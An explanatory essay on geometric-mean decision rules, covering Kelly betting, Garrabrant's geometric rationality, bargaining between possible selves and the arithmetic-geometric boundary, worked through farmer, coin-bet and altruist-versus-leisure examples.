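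xᵢ = wᵢ/L − bᵢ/vᵢ

or zero, if that number is negative. The farmer then chooses L so that the hours add up to 100.

The term bᵢ/vᵢ is the number of hours it would have taken to produce what the farmer already has. The farmer counts those hours as already worked and tries to divide the total of old and new hours by weight. If a neighbour has dug wells that will save 100 sacks in a drought, that counts as 100 hours. Adding the farmer's 100 new hours makes 200. Drought's half is already complete, so the farmer should spend 60 hours on banks, 40 on nets and none on wells. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 12* calls the equal-weight version "water-filling", because the solution resembles water poured over uneven ground, which settles at one level and leaves the highest places dry.

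A store of 50 sacks of grain that survives any disaster reduces the need for wells much more than the need for nets, because the sacks are worth 50 hours of work on wells but only five hours of work on nets.

| Sacks already in store | Hours on wells, banks, nets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 50 | 40, 29, 31 |
| 100 | 30, 28, 42 |
| 200 | 10, 26, 64 |
| 300 | 0, 18, 82 |
| 429 or more | 0, 0, 100 |

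Leverage starts to matter as soon as the farmer has any grain in store, because multiplying vᵢ by five no longer multiplies the whole payoff by five. With enough grain in store, a farmer who maximises the geometric mean allocates effort exactly as an expected-value maximiser would.

Work that pays off in every world can have the same effect. When the racetrack takes a cut, Kelly's gambler may do better by keeping some of his money. The share he bets on each horse is then the larger of zero and p − b/α, where p is the horse's chance of winning, b is the share of his money that he keeps and α is the payout per dollar. Suppose the farmer can take a job that pays one sack an hour, in grain that no disaster can destroy. By Kelly's method, the farmer should spend 89 hours at the job, 11 on nets and none on wells or banks, which raises the geometric mean from 69.7 to about 105. If the job paid less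 than 0.625 sacks an hour, the farmer should refuse it, because a suitable mixture of wells, banks and nets can guarantee that much. In biology, too, a single type that does fairly well in every kind of year can have a higher geometric mean than a mixture of specialists.

Zero can also be too low a starting point. If the family needs 20 sacks to survive, the farmer might count only the sacks beyond those 20, which means a baseline of −20. The best split is then about 54 hours on wells, 30 on banks and 16 on nets. As the family's need rises towards 62.5 sacks, the best split approaches the one an extremely cautious farmer would choose, because at 62.5 only that split feeds the family in all three worlds.

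So the farmer's best plan depends on whether zero means no harvest, no grain at all or just enough to live on. Each is a reasonable choice, but only the first makes the shares equal the weights. The rule does not determine which zero to use, and Garrabrant lists the origin of the zero points among the flaws of geometric rationality. *Geometric UDT* measures gains from what an updateful agent would do, but that would not make this farmer spread the hours. With nothing to observe before the work is over, an updateful farmer who maximises expected value would make only nets. Moving even one hour to wells would leave the locust world worse off than this starting point, so bargaining between the worlds would not change the plan.

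### Small actors and large totals

Most people who try to improve the world add a little to something that is already very large. Harwood shows why the choice of average then hardly matters. Suppose a gamble changes a total u by δ₁ with probability p₁, by δ₂ with probability p₂, and so on. The gamble multiplies the geometric mean by

(1 + δ₁/u)^p₁ × (1 + δ₂/u)^p₂ × …

If every δ is tiny compared with u, this is approximately 1 + (p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + …)/u. The sum in brackets is the expected change, so a person who maximises the geometric mean should accept nearly the same small gambles as one who maximises expected value.

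In Harwood's example, 1,000 people will die unless someone acts. One option certainly saves one person, and the other has a 1% chance of saving everyone. If we count only those 1,000 people, the geometric mean of the number of survivors is 1 for the certain rescue and zero for the gamble. If we also count a million people who are in no danger, it is 1,000,001 for the certain rescue and about 1,000,010 for the gamble, so the gamble ranks higher. Twenty-seven such people are enough to reverse the choice.

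This makes the decision depend on people whom it cannot affect. In another of Harwood's cases, two fleets of a million people each have lost contact, and half of one fleet is in danger. That fleet's captain can save 40,000 people for certain or take a 10% chance of saving all 500,000. If the other fleet has perished, the certain rescue has the higher geometric mean of survivors, at 540,000 against about 536,000. If the other fleet is safe, the gamble has the higher mean, at about 1,544,000 against 1,540,000. The captain would therefore have to consider hazards on the other fleet's route, light years away, before deciding how to help the people nearby. If the captain maximised expected value instead, the other fleet's fate would not affect the choice.

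Harwood finds this less absurd than it looks. A conservationist might reasonably take more risks with a colony of rare parrots after learning that another large colony exists. The parrot case is persuasive because the last members of a species seem to matter in a way that others don't. It is harder to see why gambling with the lives of 500,000 people in danger should be more or less reasonable because of strangers they will never meet.

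Garrabrant discusses a similar argument under the name "Large Caring". Suppose someone wants to maximise the logarithm of the total number of paperclips in all the branches of a quantum multiverse, but can affect only one branch. That branch's paperclips are a tiny part of the total, and a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so this person should maximise the expected number of paperclips in their own branch. Likewise, if the effective altruism movement already has a great deal of money, a donor who wants it to have plenty should maximise their own expected wealth and donate it.

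Garrabrant first replies that the argument assumes someone who cares about a great deal but controls very little. If people elsewhere reason the same way, that person's choice is partly a choice for them too, so it is a mistake to treat their actions as fixed. Garrabrant thinks this reply works for effective altruists, who make many correlated decisions about sums of money that add up.

Suppose the 1,000 farms in the farmer's county share a granary that holds 100,000 sacks, and the same disaster will hit them all. A farmer who considers only their own 100 hours should spend them all on nets, because the store is far above the size at which that becomes the best choice. But if all 1,000 farmers reason this way, the county will still have only 100,000 sacks after a drought or a flood. Together they have 100,000 hours and a store of 100 sacks per farm, so by the table above they should each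 spend about 30 hours on wells, 28 on banks and 42 on nets. This raises the county's geometric mean from about 162,000 sacks to 181,000. They could also split the work so that each farmer does only one job. A farmer who knew that the other 999 were all making nets should spend every hour on banks.

The reply depends on the farms facing the same disaster. If each farm faced an independent one, identical decisions would not put the county at risk, because the farms with locusts could feed the rest. Garrabrant accepts this limit. Even someone who makes the same decision in every branch may end up maximising the arithmetic mean, because the randomness outside their control averages out.

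Garrabrant's second reply is that the paperclip argument assumes its conclusion, because caring about the total number of paperclips across all branches already means adding the branches together. A person could instead care about the geometric mean across branches, and then paperclips in one branch would not make up for their absence in another. Garrabrant suspects that most people who think they care about the total are mistaken about what they want, because adding is easier to think about than multiplying.

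This is more convincing for branches than for granaries. Nobody can carry grain from a world with a flood to a world with a drought, so it is at least an open question whether a surplus in one should offset hunger in the other. But the county's stored grain is there in every world, and people can eat it whichever disaster comes. Someone who multiplies across worlds still has to add up the grain within each one, so if the store is large enough, a farmer acting alone should still spend every hour on nets.

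## Why might each possible future self be owed a share of the budget?

Whether plenty in one world can make up for hunger in another is partly a moral question, and Garrabrant's *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* treats it as a question about property. In the coin bet described earlier, with $100 to bet at even odds and a 60% chance of heads, the bettor decides for two possible people, the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails. Garrabrant regards both as stakeholders, each with a share equal to its chance of existing.

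An expected-value maximiser would value a dollar held by the heads self 1.5 times as much as a dollar held by the tails self, because the heads self is 1.5 times as likely to exist. The maximiser would therefore give the heads self everything by staking all $100 on heads. Garrabrant suggests that the tails self may already own $40 of it, in which case staking that $40 on heads means seizing it from the tails self for the greater good.

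If each self bets its own money on the outcome in which it exists, the heads self's $60 and the tails self's $40 mostly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. The budget then becomes $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails. Respecting the tails self's property costs $16 on average compared with staking everything on heads.

The Kelly bet is also $20. A Kelly bettor stakes a fraction (bp − (1 − p))/b of their wealth, where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012, *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*). At even odds b is 1, so when p is 0.6 the fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2.

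By the same argument, the farmer's drought self would get 50 hours, the flood self 30 and the locust self 20, and each would spend them preparing for its own disaster. The argument also gives a reason for ignoring leverage. Better nets make the locust self's hours more productive, but being able to make better use of a neighbour's property doesn't usually give someone a right to it.

### Where to draw the boundary around a group

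Garrabrant's second argument is about groups. Garrabrant has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. His friend Kelly has $100 and thinks tails has a 90% chance. Another friend, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance. All three can bet on the coin at even odds.

If they bet in proportion to their beliefs, Garrabrant stakes a net $20 on heads and Kelly stakes a net $80 on tails, for a combined net of $60 on tails. Marge has as much money as the two of them combined and holds the average of their beliefs. She stakes $130 on tails and $70 on heads, which is also a net $60 on tails.

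At even odds, a group of any size always bets the same amount on heads as a single bettor with the group's total wealth and the average of its members' beliefs, weighted by wealth. A member with wealth w who gives heads a probability p puts wp dollars on heads, so the group puts the sum of its members' wp on heads. Multiplying the single bettor's wealth by the weighted average belief gives the same sum.

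Pooling money makes a large difference if everyone bets only on the outcome they think likeliest. Marge stakes $200 on tails, while Garrabrant's $100 on heads and Kelly's $100 on tails cancel out. If Garrabrant and Kelly pooled their money and averaged their beliefs, they too would stake all $200 on tails, including the $100 from Garrabrant, who thinks tails is less likely. Under this rule, people have to be careful about whom they join, because one new member can change the whole group's bet. Garrabrant thinks much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw the boundaries between groups.

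This is a good reason for a committee or a married couple to bet proportionally, but a weaker one for one person with one opinion, who has nobody to merge with. Garrabrant answers that a single mind also contains a group, made up of the hypotheses it takes seriously.

### How internal bets reproduce Bayesian updating

We use Bayes' rule to update the weights of hypotheses after seeing evidence. We multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1.

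Suppose the coin lands heads. Garrabrant now has $120, Kelly has $20 and Marge has $140. Marge had given her two friends equal weight, but Garrabrant gave heads a 60% chance and Kelly gave it only 10%, so by Bayes' rule she should now trust them in the ratio six to one. Their wealth is in the same ratio. Marge's new probability of heads is 37/70, or about 53%, and on the next toss she stakes $8 of her $140 on heads. Garrabrant stakes $24 on heads and Kelly stakes $16 on tails, for a net $8 on heads, the same as Marge's stake.

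We can explain this by splitting Garrabrant and Kelly's bets into a joint bet against the house and a private bet between themselves. The joint bet lost $60 and left them with $140. The private bet determined each one's share of that money. In the private bet, the price of a dollar to be paid if the coin landed heads was 35 cents, the average of their probabilities for heads, weighted by wealth. When the coin landed heads, Garrabrant's share grew by a factor of 0.6/0.35, from one half to six sevenths, and Kelly's shrank by a factor of 0.1/0.35, from one half to one seventh. Bayes' rule uses the same calculation, with weights in place of shares of money.

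Beygelzimer and colleagues proved this for any number of Kelly bettors who trade with one another. They also simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and never changed their beliefs. After 15 tosses, 10 of them successes, each bettor's share of the money almost exactly matched the probability that a Bayesian with no initial opinion would have given to that bettor's belief. The market's odds therefore reflected the evidence even though no bettor had updated on it. They also proved that such a market never does much worse than its best member. If that member started with 1% of the money, the market's total error, measured by the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes, exceeds the member's by at most 4.6, however many rounds they play.

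A person can therefore think of their beliefs as a crowd of bettors who trade in credibility instead of money. But Bayes' rule does not require anyone to divide real money among bets in the same way. Marge could correctly update from 65% tails to 53% heads and then stake everything on heads, which is a corner solution.

### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many people think Kelly betting is too bold. *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that staking 20% of one's net worth seems a lot for a bet that loses 40% of the time, and that three losses in a row would lose the bettor about half their money. A common remedy is fractional Kelly betting, or staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. A half-Kelly bettor would put $10 on the coin instead of $20.

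Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor with more modest beliefs, whose probability is λ times the first bettor's plus (1 − λ) times the market's. At even odds the market's probability is 50%, so someone who thinks the chance of heads is 60% and bets half Kelly stakes the same amount as a full Kelly bettor who thinks it is 55%.

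Garrabrant reaches the same result by dividing the bettor into two halves with $50 each. One half trusts the bettor's own judgement and stakes $10, while the other trusts the market and stakes nothing. If the coin lands heads, the first half has $60 and the second still has $50. A strict Bayesian would leave the money there, giving the bettor's own judgement more influence next time. A half-Kelly bettor moves $5 from the first half to the second to make them equal again. Garrabrant thinks this subsidy is reasonable for people who don't fully trust their own ability to update.

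*Never Go Full Kelly* gives another reason for caution: betting too much does slightly more harm than betting too little. Someone who repeatedly staked 40% of their money on this coin would do a little worse in the long run than someone who never bet. In the discussion of the post, Demski objected that a best estimate of 60% already accounts for the bettor's uncertainty, so anyone with logarithmic utility should make the full Kelly bet on it. If the market price reflects information the bettor lacks, the bettor should change the estimate. On this view, fractional Kelly is a rough correction for overconfidence, and has no separate justification unless the bettor is more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies.

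### When the bookmaker takes a cut

Simple ownership gives the Kelly bet only if both sides of the bet are available at a fair price. Suppose a win pays 95 cents for each dollar staked. The heads self's $60 wins $57, which leaves $117 after heads. The tails self's $40 wins $38, which leaves $78 after tails. This is wasteful because the bettor is paying the bookmaker for two bets that mostly cancel out. A single bet of $17.89 on heads would leave the same $117 after heads and about $82 after tails.

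Garrabrant therefore has the selves bargain. In the Nash bargain, with no money as the zero point, the bettor chooses the stake x that maximises

(100 + 0.95x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4

The answer is $17.89, which is also what the Kelly formula gives when b is 0.95.

The argument now only starts from proportional ownership, and the bargain may not be consistent with it, since the tails self gets the whole $4 saving. If the two selves really owned $60 and $40, it would be natural to measure their gains against the $117 and $78 they could have had by betting separately. A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested a disagreement point along these lines. Both selves then gain from the bargain, but the result is no longer the Kelly bet.

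| How the selves decide | Stake | Money after heads | Money after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bets its own share | $60 on heads, $40 on tails | $117.00 | $78.00 |
| They bargain from no money | $17.89 on heads | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| They bargain from $117 and $78 | $20.36 on heads | $119.34 | $79.64 |

To derive the Kelly bet, we have to assume that each self would have nothing if the negotiations failed. This assumption is standard in bargaining problems, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that each self has property of its own.

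The bookmaker's cut also makes group boundaries matter again. Marge would now stake about $56 on tails. Garrabrant and Kelly would stake $18 on heads and $79 on tails, which is a net of about $62 on tails. They would match Marge only if they could first bet with each other for free.

### The argument from long-run growth

The usual case for Kelly betting rests on how wealth grows over repeated bets, not on fairness. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts that John Kelly responded to the risk of ruin by maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth instead of its expected value. Suppose our bettor faces the 60% coin 100 times at even odds and gets 60 heads. Kelly betting turns the $100 into about $750. Anyone who stakes everything each time goes broke at the first tails, and the chance of 100 heads in a row is about one in 15 billion trillion.

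As the number of bets grows, the chance that a Kelly bettor is richer than someone who follows any essentially different strategy approaches 1. Kelly betting is still risky. Our bettor has about an 18% chance of getting 55 heads or fewer in the 100 tosses and finishing with less than $100. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs that started with $1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000 and the unluckiest with $18. When bettors staked half the Kelly amount, the median was about $8,000 and the worst result was $145.

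Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it settled how people should invest. In *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, he argued that people should maximise the geometric mean of their returns only if their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. An investor who is almost certain to finish ahead of a rival might still finish far behind in the remaining cases, and some people care a great deal about that. Samuelson had long distrusted appeals to repetition. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he discussed a colleague who refused a single favourable bet but said he would accept a hundred, and argued that this was a fallacy. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting and has advised investors on it, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

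In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2025) worked out what investors with other utility functions should do over a long period. An investor with constant relative risk aversion should bet as a Kelly bettor would on a coin with different odds. If the investor's g is 0.5, they should bet on our coin as if heads came up 69% of the time, which means betting about $38 out of every $100. The chance of so many heads in 1,000 tosses is roughly one in a billion, but the winnings would be large enough to dominate the investor's expected utility. An investor with a g of 2 should bet as if heads came up only 55% of the time, which is almost exactly half Kelly. So most investors, unlike a Kelly bettor, should not plan for the typical result, even in the very long run.

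Demski argues in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that nearly every good argument for Kelly betting assumes logarithmic utility. Repeating a bet doesn't by itself justify the Kelly strategy, because the expected product of independent returns is the product of their expectations. Someone who wants the most money on average should therefore stake everything on every favourable bet, however many there are. Demski concludes that if this seems crazy, then most people don't want the most money on average, and they shouldn't want it for a single bet either.

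Planning for the typical outcome fares no better. In Demski's example, a fair coin triples the stake if it lands heads, and the player stakes half their money each time. A player who starts with $100 breaks even after 50 heads and 50 tails, but would have $400 after 51 heads and $25 after 49, which average $212.50. A small change in the proportion of heads therefore changes the money sixteenfold. Maximising the median instead would allow a 49% chance of catastrophe.

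In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Ole Peters argues that a person lives through gambles one after another, and so should average growth over time instead of averaging money over possibilities. This is mathematically equivalent to maximising expected logarithmic utility. Demski finds the approach ad hoc, because money has no useful average over time when it keeps growing. Peters therefore has to average some other quantity, and he picks one that leads to the logarithm.

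Demski accepts one argument for Kelly betting that doesn't depend on any assumption about utility, which is that no other strategy can beat it more than half the time. This matters to people who mainly want to be richer than their rivals. Otherwise, Demski thinks Kelly betting is a decent rule of thumb because human utility seems roughly logarithmic in money.

Some writers still treat growth as a requirement of rationality. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets each waking. In *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, Abramowitz (2025) argues that she should stake a third of her money on tails whenever she wakes, because this makes her wealth grow fastest over many repetitions, whereas staking everything would eventually bankrupt her. Samuelson's objection applies here, since the growth rate gives her no reason to bet that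 way if she plays only once or has a different utility function.

The ownership argument avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on repetition. The tails self has the same claim to $40 whether the bettor tosses the coin once or a thousand times. The argument also doesn't assume that anyone has logarithmic utility. Each self wants as much money as possible, and the logarithm comes from multiplying their payoffs.

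But for money bets like this one, an observer could not tell such a person from someone who simply has logarithmic utility, and a follower of Demski could say that the argument assumes logarithmic utility under another name. The two accounts recommend different bets when the selves' own utility is logarithmic. Garrabrant notes that if each self's utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus its wealth, bargaining between them means maximising approximately the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth. The bettor would then stake about $17 on the coin instead of $20. The growth argument doesn't support this extra caution, and Garrabrant is unsure whether to endorse it.

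### Can a possible self have a claim?

The ownership argument works only if the tails self can own money, but if the coin lands heads, that self will never exist.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, explain why we normally treat one person's possible futures differently from different people. Albert, a ten-year-old with very poor sight, has an equal chance of gaining full sight and of losing a little more of his sight. A stranger could prevent both outcomes. If the possible gain is large enough, the stranger can do nothing and tell Albert afterwards that this was the best choice for him. But if the possible gain would go to another child, Bob, while Albert still bore the risk of loss, the stranger could no longer say that Albert faced the risk for his own sake. Leaving Albert exposed would then be harder to justify.

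The bettor's two selves are like Albert's two futures. After losing $100 on tails, the bettor can be angry about the result but can't complain that somebody else got the benefit of the risk. Staking everything may still have been unwise, since a person who needs the first $100 more than the second has an excellent reason to be cautious. But that reason concerns what is good for one person, and a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows accounts for it without assuming that the bettor owes the tails self anything.

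The position changes if both selves will exist. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that choosing between gambles in such a universe is partly a problem of distributive justice. He imagines losing a leg to a shark and going to a clinic that can grow him a new one, at a small risk of ending up with no legs. It seems reasonable to agree. Then he learns that the clinic will copy his body, take the good leg from the copy and give it to him, leaving a legless twin in another ward. Price finds this much more troubling, and just as troubling if the twin is in a branch with very little weight.

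Price thinks that if only one world is real, the legless patient who might have existed has no claim on us, because "I have no duty of care to a Man Who Never Was." We give unlikely outcomes less weight because we are fairly confident that the people in them won't exist. This reason no longer holds if all the branches are real, because suffering in a low-weight branch is still real.

Proportional ownership faces a serious difficulty because it needs both future selves to have claims on the budget and needs those claims to be weighted by probability. If both selves are real, they may have claims, but it isn't obvious why the tails self should own $40 instead of $50. An equal division would mean not betting at all. If only one self will be real, weighting them by probability makes sense, but one of the two owners is imaginary.

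A defender could say the claim belongs to whichever self turns out to be actual. If the bettor stakes everything on heads and the coin lands tails, somebody will be left with nothing. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off…*, argues that it matters morally whether a person is worse off than they could have been, and the ruined bettor is. However, this complaint does not justify a 60–40 split. Either self could have had $200 if the bettor had staked everything on the right side. Under the Kelly bet, the heads self falls $80 short of that and the tails self $120 short. The bettor would minimise the larger shortfall by keeping the $100, and the average shortfall by staking everything on heads.

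Some philosophers think that people who might never exist can matter to fairness. *Equality for Prospective People* defends equal life prospects for everyone who has a chance of coming into existence, and O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses the related question of whether egalitarians can explain such judgements. But these debates are about different possible people. *Equality for Prospective People* treats each individual's life as a unity, so even if it is right, it doesn't follow that one bettor's possible futures have competing claims on the same $100.

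Garrabrant also describes the argument as respecting one's "epistemic subagents", the parts of a mind that hold different hypotheses. These parts exist now, however the coin lands, so Price's objection does not apply to them. Marge has two, one that agrees with Garrabrant and one that agrees with Kelly, and she might well feel each deserves control of $100. But if each only wanted the most money on average, the first would bet its $100 on heads and the second would bet the same amount on tails. Marge's net bet would be zero, whereas the Kelly bet is $60 on tails. Respect for her subagents would therefore give Marge a reason to divide her money between the two hypotheses, but it wouldn't give either subagent a reason to set money aside for the outcome it thinks less likely.

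## Should people work only in the worlds where their effort counts most?

The volunteer whose campaign may be hopeless has 20 free hours a week in either world. If she works all 20 when the campaign can succeed and rests when it can't, she achieves a lot for the hours she works. But then only the version of her whose campaign is hopeless gets to rest.

Garrabrant considers a person who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third devoted to playing video games. They might be in any of five equally weighted worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and they can see which one it is. Each moment of work has a tiny chance of saving the world, and that chance is proportional to the world's number, so leverage is five times as high in world 5 as in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of their time that they work in world i. Their policy consists of these five shares, each from 0 to 1.

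If the two-thirds could outvote the one-third, this person would never play. A more even-handed plan is to work two-thirds of the time in every world. Counting all the time in one world as one unit, this plan takes 3.33 units of work across the five worlds. Multiplying the work in each world, pᵢ, by its leverage and adding the results gives a world-saving total of p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅, which here is 10. The person may then notice that work in world 1 achieves very little, and that they could play there and work harder in world 5.

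### When games in one world replace games in another

Garrabrant first models the choice as a Nash bargain between two parties, an altruist with a power of 2/3 and a player with a power of 1/3. (A party's power is the exponent on its gain.) The altruist's payoff is the world-saving total, and the player's payoff is all the time left for games in the five worlds together. If both start from zero, the best plan is the one that maximises

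(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)² × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)

The answer is to work full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and not at all in worlds 1 and 2. This takes 3 units of work and raises the world-saving total to 12. Both parties' payoffs are 20% higher than they would be from working two-thirds of the time in every world.

A geometric mean between parties can still produce a corner solution in every world, with all the time going to either work or games. Suppose the person divided their time in both world 2 and world 4. Moving work from world 2 to world 4 would leave the total time for games unchanged and add two to the altruist's payoff for each unit moved. They should keep moving work until world 2 has no work left or world 4 has no games left. The best plan therefore divides the time in at most one world. If the powers were 60% and 40%, for example, the person would work 60% of the time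 in world 3, all the time in worlds 4 and 5, and never in worlds 1 and 2.

For the farmer, each world's harvest was a separate factor in the product. Here the product has only two factors, each a sum over worlds. Multiplying them prevents the altruist from taking all the player's time, but the plan can still leave no time for games in world 5 and make up for it with more in worlds 1 and 2.

### Giving each world's player a separate claim

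Garrabrant objects to pooling, which means adding up what a preference gets in several worlds and treating the total as one party's payoff. Pooling may suit the altruist, who can care as much about saving another world as about saving this one. But the wish to play video games is usually a local preference, meaning that it concerns only the world its holder is in. Someone who works every waking hour in world 5 doesn't enjoy the games they would have played in world 1. Garrabrant reports that the part of him that likes games, if asked before seeing which world was actual, would prefer fewer hours spread equally across futures to more hours concentrated in a few.

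The second model therefore has five players, one for each world. Each has a power of 1/15 and a payoff of 1 − pᵢ, the time for games in that world alone. The altruist is still one party with a power of 2/3, or 10/15. Writing W for the world-saving total, the best plan maximises

W¹⁰ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Garrabrant's proof relies only on the fact that the geometric mean of a set of numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Garrabrant multiplies the first player's factor by 10, the second's by 20, and so on up to 50 for the fifth, which doesn't change which plan is best. The product now has 15 factors: ten copies of W, the world-saving total, and 10i(1 − pᵢ) for each of the five worlds. The ten copies of W add up to 10W. The other five factors add up to 150 − 10W, because 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150 and the subtracted terms, 10ipᵢ, add up to 10W. The 15 factors therefore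 add up to 150 under any plan, so their arithmetic mean is always 10.

Their geometric mean can't be more than 10, and it reaches 10 only if all 15 factors are equal to 10. Setting 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10 gives

pᵢ = (i − 1)/i

These shares give W = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as required, so this is the best plan.

| Policy | Time worked in worlds 1 to 5 | Units of work | World-saving total |
|---|---|---|---|
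| Two-thirds everywhere | 67%, 67%, 67%, 67%, 67% | 3.33 | 10 |
| One player for all worlds | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 3 | 12 |
| One player in each world | 0%, 50%, 67%, 75%, 80% | 2.72 | 10 |

The plan with separate players does as much to save the world as working two-thirds of the time in every world, and it takes 18% less work. It still assigns more work where leverage is higher, but no player has to give up games completely. Garrabrant would regard a share of 100% in any world as a sign that the plan was exploiting that world's player. A share of 0% in world 1 doesn't exploit the altruist there in the same way, because that altruist also cares about the other worlds and is glad the effort goes to them.

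### Why the shares follow leverage and not weight

The same method works for worlds of unequal weight, if each player's power is proportional to the weight of that player's world. Let a be the altruist's power, v the leverage in a given world and V the average leverage, weighted by the worlds' weights. The share of time for games in that world is then

(1 − a) × V/v

as long as this does not exceed 1 in any world. (If it does, the person only plays there, and the shares for the remaining worlds need recalculating.) In a world of average leverage, somebody who is two-thirds altruist works exactly two-thirds of the time. In a world with twice the average leverage, they play half as much. If no world needs this correction, the world-saving total matches that of the flat plan, and the total work is no higher.

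A world's weight affects the answer only through the average. Two worlds with the same leverage get the same division of time even if one is ten times as likely, because the extra weight increases the value of work and games there by the same factor. This is almost the reverse of the farmer's result, in which the shares depended on weight but not on leverage. Garrabrant's example therefore supports spreading effort across worlds, but not proportional allocation.

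Suppose the volunteer is two-thirds devoted to the campaign and one-third to her evenings off. Her work achieves ten times as much per hour if the campaign can succeed, and she gives that hopeful world a weight of 0.3. If she pools her rest across the two worlds, she works all 20 hours a week in the hopeful world and none in the other. Without pooling, she works about 17.4 hours in the hopeful world and still none in the other. Her hours in the hopeful world then fall to 16 if its weight rises to 0.5, and to 13⅓ if she is certain of it. She works more in the hopeful world when it is unlikely because the tired volunteer in that world then has very little bargaining power, even though nearly all the good she can do is there.

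### Would the player in world 5 agree?

Switching from the flat plan to Garrabrant's plan cuts the player's share of the time in world 5 from a third to a fifth, and raises it in world 1 from a third to all of it. The altruist gains nothing, since the world-saving total is 10 either way.

Whether world 5's player has a fair complaint depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Garrabrant measures everyone's gains from zero, so a fifth of the time is a gain. But if talks between the worlds broke down, the altruist and the player in each world could still bargain with each other. In world i they would maximise (i × pᵢ)² × (1 − pᵢ). The leverage i only multiplies this by a constant, so they would work two-thirds of the time in every world. If the wider bargain started from there, every player would insist on at least a third of the time. No world could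 then work more than two-thirds of the time, so the world-saving total could not rise above 10 and the wider bargain would change nothing.

Garrabrant calls the graded plan the most updateless version because it allows as much trade between worlds as possible. He thinks there might be a case for playing more than this, since the parts of the person in other worlds aren't present to enforce their wishes, but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less. But separate bargains do give an argument for playing less in worlds 1 and 2, because an altruist who finds herself in world 1 and can't count on extra work elsewhere would want to use the little leverage she has.

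A simpler assumption also gives the same percentages. Suppose someone's utility in world i is i × pᵢ + log(1 − pᵢ), with the natural logarithm, so each extra hour of games adds less than the one before. A little more work increases utility at the rate i and reduces it at the rate 1/(1 − pᵢ). The two rates are equal when pᵢ = (i − 1)/i, which is Garrabrant's plan. This person maximises expected utility without making bargains or thinking about the other worlds. If somebody works long hours when the stakes are high but always keeps an evening free, the most likely explanation is that they value their only free evening of the week more than they would value a fifth.

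The two accounts give different results if effort becomes twice as effective in every world. The expected-utility maximiser then works half the time in world 1 and 90% of the time in world 5. The bargainers' plan stays the same, because it depends only on leverage relative to the average.

### What to add and what to multiply

Garrabrant calls the line between the payoffs a person adds and the payoffs they multiply the arithmetic-geometric boundary. On one side of it, a loss to one part is acceptable if another part gains more. On the other side, each part has a claim of its own. Moving this boundary is enough to produce every plan discussed so far:

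- If the person adds everything, at some exchange rate between games and world-saving, each world is all work or all play, apart from ties.
- If they pool the games across worlds and pool the world-saving across worlds, then multiply the two totals, they work only in worlds 3, 4 and 5.
- If they pool the world-saving but not the games, they work more as leverage rises, from 0% to 80%.
- If they pool neither, they work two-thirds of the time everywhere, and leverage makes no difference.

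Garrabrant thinks the boundary can be too wide or too narrow. If it is too wide, the plan may give everything to a utility monster, an imaginary being that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that the total benefit is highest when it has them all. If it is too narrow, people divide their effort among actions in proportion to how useful each one is, instead of doing what works best. Suppose the volunteer raises nine times as much money per hour by telephone as by handing out leaflets. If she divided her time in proportion to these results, she would spend a tenth of it on leaflets. That would be silly, because nobody would lose anything if she stopped handing them out.

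Two readers of Garrabrant's work suggested adding things that are commensurable and multiplying things that aren't. One of them said to add within groups whose members share a common currency and would willingly sacrifice for each other. This works well for the leaflets, since both methods raise money for the same campaign. It works less well for the video games, because the volunteer's willingness to sacrifice may depend on whether she knows which world she is in. Before she knows, she might happily agree to give up every evening in the hopeful world in return for free evenings in the other. Once she is in the hopeful world, she might feel that she is getting nothing in return. One reader also found it strange to treat different views inside one head as incommensurable, while the other thought it was fine.

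Garrabrant offers no rule for where to draw the boundary. He is happy for some parts of himself to exploit each other but not for others to do so, and says the same of his family, his country, his species and the branches of a quantum multiverse. He suggests people might want to draw the boundary narrowly while still learning and perhaps widen it later. Mathematics probably can't settle the question, since both models apply the same bargaining rule correctly and differ only in who counts as a party. A person who doesn't mind which of their possible selves gets the free time should pool it.

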